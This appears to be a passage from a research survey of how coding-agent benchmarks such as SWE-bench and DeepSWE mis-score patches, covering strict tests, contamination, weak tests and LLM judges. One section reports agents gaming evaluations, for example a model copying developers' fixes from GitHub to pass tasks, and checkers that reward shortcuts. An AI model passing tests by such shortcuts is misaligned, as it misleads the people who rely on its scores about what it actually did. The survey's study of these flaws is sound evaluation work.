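An implementation detail can also be much smaller than a function name. In django-14771, a task from the web framework Django, the program has to restart itself with the same command-line options. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a patch by Google's Gemini that passed each option as two items in a list, whereas the developers had joined the two into one item. Python accepts both forms, but the test compares the whole list with the developers' version, so it rejects the patch.

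### How many of the 500 tasks are flawed

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited problems are also flawed. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that its model had trouble solving, and a problem whose tests reject correct work is more likely to be in that group.

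An earlier report for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), gave a lower estimate of 5% to 10% flawed problems. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading agents had solved, and found that 14 (35%) were invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to problems that only one or two agents had solved gives 10%.

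The disagreement comes mainly from OpenAI's reviewers finding flaws more often, perhaps because six engineers notice more than two researchers do. A difference in strictness is an unlikely explanation, because Brand and Denain deliberately applied a strict standard to get an upper limit. OpenAI's set of hard problems was also larger, but this explains little of the gap. If 35% of its 138 problems were invalid, there would be 48 of them, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is still within Epoch's range.

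Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to review all 500 problems. Each model received the issue and the tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both answered no for 117 problems, or 23%. On problems that people had already assessed, the method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. At those rates, the missed problems and false alarms roughly cancel out, so the true share would also be about 23%. However, the trial used clear cases, and the method may do worse on borderline ones.

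The two researchers then checked the flags by running code. They had a language model loosen the tests wherever it also classified them as going beyond the issue. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on the developers' patch and the other patches that had passed before. For the flagged problems, thirty leading agents had produced 2,186 patches that failed only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, and 61% of these patches passed the loosened tests.

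Loosening any test will let more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 problems that neither model had flagged. When the model was allowed to leave the tests unchanged, it always did. When it had to loosen something, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these were for five problems, and in four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong for the same reason. Counting them all as correct would add between 33 and 60 solved problems to each agent's total, so that increase is an upper limit on how many of the agent's correct solutions the strict tests rejected.

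That correction would change the rank of 28 of the 30 agents, by up to ten places. The leading agents' scores were already so close that a modest number of wrongly rejected patches could reorder them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the top two entries each solved 396 problems and the next six were within 14 of them. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compared every pair among the top ten and found no statistically significant difference.

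### SWE-bench Pro and the audit of July 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and solutions often involve several files. People rewrote each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements. Where a task needs new functions or classes that other code will use, they added an *interface* giving the names, locations and inputs. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) explains that this should prevent a viable solution from failing because it uses a name the tests don't expect, as happens in pylint-4551.

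Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit that began with an automated filter. The filter examined the instructions, the tests and the attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task, and they found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

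- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the instructions leave open.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, and the other three categories mostly cause false fails. Maintainers may also not want a patch that passes sound tests, as METR (2026) found when it asked them to review such patches.

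OpenAI's summary of the two reviews is that about 30% of tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed over, so any faults in those would raise the figure.

### How a model can pass a broken task

When OpenAI published the audit, the best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, which raises that minimum to 105.

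Low-coverage tests explain some of this, because they make a task easier to pass. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks) there. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agent review's count, or 36 by the engineers' count, and the faults in those tasks should have made them harder to pass.

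Some of those passes may come from good guesses. A strict test rejects some correct solutions but not all, and a model that has learned from millions of programs will often make the same choices as the original developers. Aggarwal and Hu found four problems that nearly all the leading agents passed even though the tests require an unstated detail, such as an exact error message.

Models may also have seen the answers during training, a problem known as *contamination*. Both benchmarks use public projects, and the models learn from public code. OpenAI reported in its February audit that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1. The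 model could have learned this from Django's release notes without having seen the benchmark.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models about each Verified problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the developers' patch or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash produced the new username rule and its line numbers when given only the problem's identifier. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete patch. These results show that the models were trained on some of the material, but they don't measure how much this raised the scores.

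*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models only the text of an issue and asked them to name the file that contained the bug. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 was correct up to 76% of the time. Some issues strongly hint at where the bug is, so memory doesn't account for all of its correct answers.

Contamination and strict tests make each other worse. A strict test may require a particular function name or error message, which a model can reproduce if it has memorised the developers' patch but otherwise has to guess. The test can therefore favour memorisation over the ability to solve the problem.

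An agent with internet access can also look up the fix while it works. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark by researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI, describes a leading model that copied the developers' solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. It could still solve 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Sometimes the fix is already on the machine, in the project's stored history of changes. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. This stops an agent from looking up the answer but can't remove what a model learned in training.

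### Datacurve's audit and its own benchmark

In May 2026 the company Datacurve published error rates for the tests in SWE-bench Pro, based on individual attempts. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from the benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, for 900 trials. An LLM judge then assessed whether each patch solved the problem. According to the judge, the tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

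As worded, these are rates within each class, so 24% of the correct patches failed and 8.5% of the wrong ones passed. They would mean something quite different if they were shares of all 900 trials. The table shows both readings, assuming 540 correct patches and 360 wrong ones.

| | Rates within each class | Shares of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that fail | 130 of 540 | 216 of 540 |
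| Wrong patches that pass | 31 of 360 | 77 of 360 |
| Wrong patches among all that pass | 7% | 19% |

The wording fits the first column better, but only the actual number of correct patches could settle the question. The sample is also effectively smaller than 900 trials. A test that requires a name the task doesn't state can reject all 30 attempts at that task, so the result depends heavily on which 30 tasks Datacurve drew. In the extreme case, where the attempts at each task either all pass or all fail, the margin of error on the 24% would be about 15 percentage points either way.

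Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-bench Pro, because it makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, released that same month. Measured with the same judge, DeepSWE had a false-pass rate of 0.3% and a false-fail rate of 1.1%. The high false-fail rate for SWE-bench Pro is plausible, since OpenAI's audit also found many tests that reject correct work. DeepSWE's near-perfect result needs support beyond Datacurve's own test.

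DeepSWE has 113 tasks in five programming languages. Its builders wrote the tasks, reference solutions and tests themselves, so no public pull request contains the answers. The tests should check what the program does, without depending on how a particular developer wrote it.

Outside audits have been less favourable. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran each reference solution against its own task's tests. All 113 failed at first because of a mistake in Kim's set-up. After Kim corrected it, four still failed, and they failed again when run alone. The cause could be a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in the software environment, but a task can't be used to grade other solutions fairly if its reference solution fails.

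*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong patches among those that had passed. An AI agent compares each patch with the task's instructions and writes new tests for any requirement the patch seems to violate. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and a second agent agrees that the instructions call for the behaviour. On DeepSWE, 1,240 of 2,848 passing patches (43.5%) failed at least one such test. The figure was 29.2% for SWE-bench Pro and 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified.

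These numbers don't show that DeepSWE has the worst tests of the three. Its patches came from several models, while the other two benchmarks' patches all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSWE's tasks are also long, so each patch has more requirements to violate, and a single violation is enough to refute it. In one task, the agent had to let users assign values to part of a list in reverse order. A patch that passed mishandled assigning the list to itself backwards, because it overwrote values it still needed. This is a real bug, though some people would say the patch solved the task.

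Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's false-pass rate of 0.3%. The 1,240 refuted patches are 20% of all 6,236 DeepSWE trials and, if every patch that failed the original tests was wrong, 27% of the wrong patches. Whichever denominator Datacurve used, Yao and colleagues found a false-pass rate at least 60 times as high. They also found underspecified task descriptions in DeepSWE, including one that is unclear about how to handle a file path containing a colon. Neither audit directly tests Datacurve's 1.1% false-fail rate, because Kim ran only reference solutions and Yao and colleagues examined only patches that had passed.

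Newly written tasks protect against contamination only for a while. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that models score lower on altered versions of 89 DeepSWE tasks than on the originals. It also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that a hidden test for a music task checks, although the instructions give none of them.

### Repairing the instructions or the tests

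When a test requires something that the instructions don't mention, a benchmark builder can add it to the instructions or remove it from the test. Dan and colleagues changed the instructions. They required the instructions to state every behaviour that a hidden test checks, without revealing how the developers implemented it. If the fault lay in the test, they usually dropped the task. To check a repair, they gave the new instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, and kept the change only if that engineer's code passed.

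One repaired task asks for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the test expects `Sample`, but the old instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`, and every agent failed. Once the instructions said to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems that tried the task solved it.

In total the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which is 66% of the benchmark. However, 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, often so that the checker ran the relevant tests instead of the project's entire suite, so 66% is not the share of tasks with unfair tests. Of the 480 tasks, 141 had tests with unstated requirements and another 15 had instructions that contradicted the tests, together 21% of the original benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. Most of the failures that once looked like limits of the models have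 disappeared, though the models may have memorized some of the public fixes.

Adding too much to the instructions gives away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) gives an example from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, in which an agent must write a new function that chooses a language setting. The agent needs to be told the function's name, location and inputs, because the tests call it. Fuller hints, like those in SWE-bench Pro, also name the system command to run and the settings to prefer, which is much of what the agent would otherwise have to work out.

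The paper proposes revealing only the new names that the code and the tests share. In 131 selected SWE-bench Pro tasks, this revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 under a broad policy modelled on the benchmark's own hints. About half of the tasks had no shared name to reveal. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 tasks with the short list and between 92 and 95 with longer lists, so the extra names helped very little.

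The alternative is to loosen the tests. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, describes a task in which a program must accept a description stored in a particular text format. The original tests also required the program to convert descriptions from an older format, which was not part of the task. After the builders removed that check, three previously failing patches by Claude Opus passed.

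Loosening a test too much can make it accept wrong work. One of the tests that Aggarwal and Hu had a model rewrite was supposed to check the location of a file for the tool pylint. The new version accepts any full path containing "pylint", including wrong ones such as `/tmp/pylint`.

### Reference programs and published audits

Some benchmarks avoid testing internal details by comparing the finished program with an existing one. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which agents build a large program over many steps, does this where it can. If the task is to write a database that behaves like SQLite, the checker can send the same commands to the agent's program and to SQLite and compare the results. The agent can name and organise its code however it likes, and the existing program provides the right answer for any command the builders try. For other tasks, the benchmark uses official conformance tests,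 which the maintainers of a language or protocol publish for checking new implementations.

This works only for software that has a trustworthy original to copy. The original's quirks can also become hidden requirements unless the builders compare only documented behaviour, as *Multi-step SWE* does. The method reduces false fails but doesn't solve contamination, because a model may have seen the original's source code.

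Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The audit trail would report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did to prevent leaks, and a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. OpenAI's two audits fall short of this because OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a model's score, or check whether the engineers judged those tasks correctly. Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE, but disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how it was checked.

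## Wrong or unwanted patches that pass the tests

Tests that reject correct patches make a model look worse than it is. The same tests can also make it look better, because a patch that passes all of them can still have any of these problems:

- It handles the issue wrongly for some inputs.
- It fixes the issue but damages something else in the code base.
- It works, but the project's maintainers wouldn't accept it.

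Better tests can expose wrong behaviour and damage, but only the maintainers can say what they would accept.

### Reading the accepted patches

The simplest way to find wrong patches is to compare each one with the developers' own. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) did this for SWE-agent with GPT-4, which led the SWE-bench leaderboard at the time. The leaderboard listed 286 tasks as solved, and the logs for 251 of them showed that every test had passed. Three researchers independently read each of the 251 patches alongside the issue and the developers' fix.

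| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91 | 36% |
| Incorrect | 32 | 13% |
| Incomplete | 37 | 15% |
| Changes different files or functions from the developers' patch | 9 | 4% |
| Issue or its comments contain the solution | 82 | 33% |

Aleithan and colleagues say weak tests let through 78 of the 251 patches they examined (31%), which were incorrect, incomplete or in a different place. Counting only the 91 patches they classed as correct lowers the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, but much of that drop isn't due to wrong code. The lower score also excludes patches copied from the issue, which can still be correct, and 35 of the original 286 tasks, whose logs didn't confirm the result. Removing only the 78 patches from the 251 would leave a score of 7.5%.

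People can also misjudge a patch by reading it. One patch in the "incorrect" group lets programs iterate over Django's `OrderedSet` in reverse. The developers' version reverses the dictionary that stores the set, and the agent's version reverses that dictionary's keys. The two should behave identically, because Python defines reversing a dictionary as reversing its keys, but the paper concludes that their outputs differ.

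On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers judged 25 of the agent's 112 accepted patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete. OpenAI's reviewers had screened those tasks mainly for unfair tests, which does little to filter out weak ones. The study covers only one agent, so it can't show whether weak tests affect how agents rank.

### New tests for old patches

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to write tests for cases that the developers missed. The model picks the file, function and lines where new tests belong and then writes them, with 61 attempts per task. The system runs each test on both the reference patch and the agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

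One task involves a function in seaborn, a charting library, that fits a curve to points. The function should handle missing x or y values, but the original test covers only data with values missing from both. A patch from an IBM agent removes missing values from the x and y lists separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x has a missing value.

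The researchers also found a fault in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. When a result spanned two lines, the program could record a test's description as its name. Such errors affected the lists of required tests for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, reading the logs correctly exposed 79 wrong patches and the new tests exposed 92, or 169 in total without duplicates. The total was 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark.

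These corrections changed the positions of 11 of the 45 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 18 of the 44 on SWE-bench Lite. The differences in score were small. Amazon's agent had led SWE-bench Verified by 55.0% to 54.2%, but it lost seven patches and the runner-up lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

UTBoost found inadequate tests for only 26 of the 500 tasks. Its successor, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), strengthened the tests for 251. GPT-5 first writes tests for the lines of code connected to the reference patch. It then writes wrong patches that pass the original tests, and new tests that reject them. This is a form of mutation testing in which the wrong patches contain plausible misunderstandings of the issue instead of altered symbols.

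The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 accepted patches by the top 30 agents. The older system's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and all 30 agents changed position. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

However, these tests treat the reference patch's behavior as correct, so they can be too strict in the same way as the developers' tests. The researchers inspected them by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

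Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the agent has to change how the program passes a password to the PostgreSQL database. The reference patch converts the password to text first, and the new test supplies a password that isn't text. This test rejects 25 patches, although the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords.

### Damage outside the issue

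The PASS_TO_PASS tests are meant to catch such damage, but SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so it can miss damage that other test files would reveal. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on 877 accepted patches from three agents. After setting aside tests of coding style, they found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests the reference patch passes. Removing these patches lowers the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

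In one of these cases, an agent changed how Django encodes session data, which made the encoded data incompatible with Django's existing decoding function. A test of that function caught the fault, but the benchmark doesn't run the file containing the test.

Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that no existing test would reveal. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that use the changed code, gives a language model the generated patch and the reference patch, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch and discards those with inconsistent results. They found that 260 of the 877 generated patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference patch.

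A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the correct behavior. Eleven of the wrong patches made the requested change but broke something else. Another six fixed only part of the problem.

One of the harmful patches was for SymPy. A user had turned off automatic evaluation and then couldn't create the point (1, 2), because SymPy wrongly reported that its coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. The user's example now works, but SymPy also accepts points with imaginary coordinates in that mode, which it should reject.

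If 22 in every 77 of the 260 differing patches are wrong, about 74 of them are wrong. Adding the 23 wrong patches that only the full test suites caught gives 97, or 11% of all accepted patches. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, and if all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. The three agents rank in the same order either way, though removing every differing patch narrows the gap between second and third place from 7.2 points to 2.2.

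Estimates for SWE-bench Verified therefore run from 1% to more than 20%, partly because the agents differ and partly because researchers differ in how they treat behaviour the instructions don't specify. Yao and colleagues relied on the instructions and found 7.6%, while SWE-ABS relies more on the reference patch and reports 20%. About a tenth is a reasonable estimate for patches that clearly violate the request.

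Reviewers who read the tests find far fewer weak ones. Dan and colleagues list insufficient tests as the main defect in only 34 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In one, the tests cover only what happens when a cache reports an error, so a cache that never stores anything passes. Reviewers can see when a test requires something the instructions don't mention, but they can easily overlook a missing test until a wrong patch passes.

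### Security patches that stop only the crash

Benchmarks for security patches often run only one test, a *proof of concept*, which is an input known to trigger the vulnerability. The patch passes if the program no longer crashes. An agent can therefore pass by adding a check where the program crashes, without fixing the cause.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a patch for mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. A wrong number in its code meant that it sometimes didn't. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and crashed. The developers corrected the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the operation that had crashed, so other operations can still crash for the same reason. If the first argument is a real list, the program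 passes the check and continues with the wrong data.

PatchBench has 213 tasks in C and C++, chosen because the cause of the crash lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. For each task, the researchers generate more inputs that trigger the fault and many that should work normally. A patch must prevent every crash, produce the same results as the reference patch on the normal inputs, and pass the project's tests.

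On average across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. The agents also ranked differently on these two measures. GPT-5, running in the OpenHands agent framework, ranked fourth for stopping the original crash (96.2%) but eighth for passing every check (42.3%). Gemini 3.5 Flash, in the same framework, stopped far fewer crashes (77.9%) but passed every check slightly more often (44.1%).

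The selection of tasks makes the gap larger than it would be for vulnerabilities in general. The stricter verdicts seem mostly correct. Eighteen patches by OpenAI's Codex agent failed only the comparison with the reference patch's output, and Shen and colleagues inspected them and found that none fixed the vulnerability. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the vulnerability's cause in place.

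Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, evaluated three models on 112 past bugs from 84 projects, using tests that the projects' developers had added with their fixes.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the project's earlier tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
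| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' new tests. The project's earlier tests caught few of these failures, since nearly every patch passed them. For example, one bug made PHP's `range()` function crash when given a number and an empty list. A patch can stop the crash and pass PHP's earlier tests by making the function reject a number paired with text as well as a number paired with an empty list. But `range(9.9, '0')` is supposed to work, so this patch fails the developers' new test, which checks that call.

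The developers' tests may also reject some correct security patches, as they do in SWE-bench, so the true share of wrong patches is probably somewhat lower than one in three. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at the security company 1Password, describes similar partial fixes by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It uses vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Its six cases are too few to estimate a rate.

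### Passing without doing the task

Some agents pass a test without doing the task. The model that copied fixes from GitHub lost 32% of the passes it got that way when it had to work without them. Dan and colleagues also cite another team's repair of SWE-bench Pro, in which blocking such shortcuts turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. A fixed, known checker is vulnerable to shortcuts because it checks the same few things every time and gives a shortcut the same score as real work. A shortcut that works once will keep working, and a model trained on the checker's results will learn to use it.

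### What maintainers would merge

A patch can also do everything the issue asks and still be badly written or inconsistent with the rest of the project. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers which patches they would accept. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

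The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so even good patches often fail review. METR adjusts for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68.

The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that, on average, the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing gives about 33%, which is 24 points below 58%. By this calculation, about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests would still be unacceptable. METR summarizes the share as "roughly half".

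The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and that alone could put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and the pytest figure depends on one person's standards.

The maintainers said whether each rejected patch failed to resolve the issue, broke other code or was poorly written. The reasons for rejection varied by model.

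| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Outcome of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Lowest number passing the tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted than for 3.5 Sonnet, but also more rejected for not resolving the issue |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Few more accepted than for 3.7 Sonnet; fewer failed the tests, but more were rejected only for code quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |
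| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models |

Some of the gap therefore comes from wrong behaviour and damage that the tests missed, and some from code quality, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. Researchers have since tried to score quality with rubrics.

METR also estimated the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model can complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

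The reviews differed from normal practice. Projects usually run automatic tests and style checks on each submission (*continuous integration*), but METR couldn't provide this for old versions of the code. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated check and asked them to overlook missing tests. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model it tested dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

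The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

In a smaller 2025 study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The human patches for those tasks averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results aren't directly comparable.

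### Why METR found so few false fails

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one issue (3.7%). This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found flaws in at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, most of them tests that reject correct work.

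Part of the difference could be chance. With one case in 27, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also didn't choose the patches at random, and they came from only three projects. OpenAI's detailed examples came from two others, pylint and SymPy.

The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, and searched among problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve. METR looked at particular patches that had failed. If such a patch is wrong anyway, rejecting it is correct even when the test is too strict. METR's models were also weaker than those of 2026, so more of their failures were probably real mistakes.

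METR also set a higher standard for a false fail, because the maintainers had to be willing to merge the patch. They accepted only about four in ten of the AI patches that passed the tests. If they were equally demanding about working patches that failed, they would have turned down more than half, and METR would have counted those as correctly rejected by the tests.

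## Language models that judge code by reading it, from 2023 on

METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had already passed the tests and rejected many of them. Few benchmark builders can afford that much human review, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. *On the Effectiveness of LLM as a judge for Code Generation* (2026) gives two reasons for using an LLM judge: human review is costly, and automatic scores capture only part of what makes an output good.

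### What a judge receives and returns

Besides the specification and the code, some prompts include a reference solution. Others tell the judge to write its own solution first and compare the code with that, so nobody has to supply one. The judge then returns one of three kinds of verdict:

- a score for one program, for instance from one to five
- a yes or no on whether one program meets the specification
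- a choice between two programs

A language model's choice between two programs can help a developer select among several attempts, which pass@k assumes somebody can do. The choice doesn't show that the selected program works, since both programs may be wrong.

ICE-Score, which Terry Yue Zhuo introduced in 2023, had GPT-3.5 rate code from 0 to 4 for usefulness or functional correctness, with or without a reference solution. CodeJudge, a 2024 method by Weixi Tong and Tianyi Zhang, had the model work through the code step by step before deciding whether it was correct. In another version, the model listed the code's faults and the method deducted points based on their severity.

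### Accuracy on harder problems

Early tests of LLM judges included only fairly simple coding problems, and the best models came close to a perfect score. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder set built from 1,055 competition problems. Each of its 5,352 pairs has one correct and one incorrect response, according to the problem's stored tests, so random guessing would score 50%. The judge chooses between two programs in 2,103 pairs, between two repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and between two test cases in 840. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses, so the mistakes are often subtle.

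The most accurate of the 26 judges were "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, beat models trained specifically as judges, including some with as many as 70 billion parameters.

Judges still made many errors on hard problems. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) ran a GPT model on the same pairs. When the correct program came first, the model chose it in 97% of the easy pairs but only 60% of the hard ones. The benchmark's design accounts for part of that drop, because Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many strong judges got them right. Some apparent errors may also be correct judgments, since a program can pass every stored test and still be wrong.

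*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compares using models to predict whether code is correct with using them to write tests for it. Both approaches struggled on harder problems, but combining them worked consistently better than either alone. The tests were also more accurate and more varied when the model wrote them in sequence instead of independently.

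### Correct code that judges reject

Jiang and colleagues got better results when judges compared two programs than when they scored each one separately. But a developer often has only one program and wants to know whether it works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested yes-or-no verdicts on more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a small collection of algorithms with known bugs). Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, so they could measure both the false-fail rate and the false-pass rate.

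Five models judged the programs under three prompts. The direct prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation. The full prompt asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. Each cell below gives the rate under the direct prompt, then the full prompt.

| Judge | False passes, HumanEval | False fails, HumanEval | False fails, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
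| GPT-4o | 2.4% → 0% | 26.2% → 73.2% | 35.9% → 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% → 5.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 34.7% → 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 36.0% | 58.5% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 6.1% | 57.3% → 84.1% | 74.7% → 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 48.8% | 60.9% → 74.3% |

On all three sets of tasks, every model rejected more correct code under the full prompt than under the direct one. GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, it rejected 43 correct programs and accepted 4 buggy ones under the direct prompt. Under the full prompt, it rejected 120 correct programs and accepted no buggy ones, and its overall accuracy fell from 86% to 63%.

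Asking for an explanation without a fix raised GPT-4o's false-fail rate on HumanEval to 58.5%. It lowered Mistral's false-fail rate to 31.1% but more than doubled its false-pass rate, to 14.6%. On QuixBugs, Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs with or without an explanation.

These prompts ask for the verdict first, so an explanation written afterwards can't inform it. The request for a fix may also push the model towards "no" by suggesting that the code needs fixing. Jin and Chen cite evidence that judges do better when they analyse the code before deciding, as CodeJudge has them do. Their results are therefore a reason to be wary of asking for a verdict before a justification, but they don't show that reasoning makes judges worse.

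Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations of false fails by the main reason given:

| Reason for rejecting correct code | Share |
|---|---|
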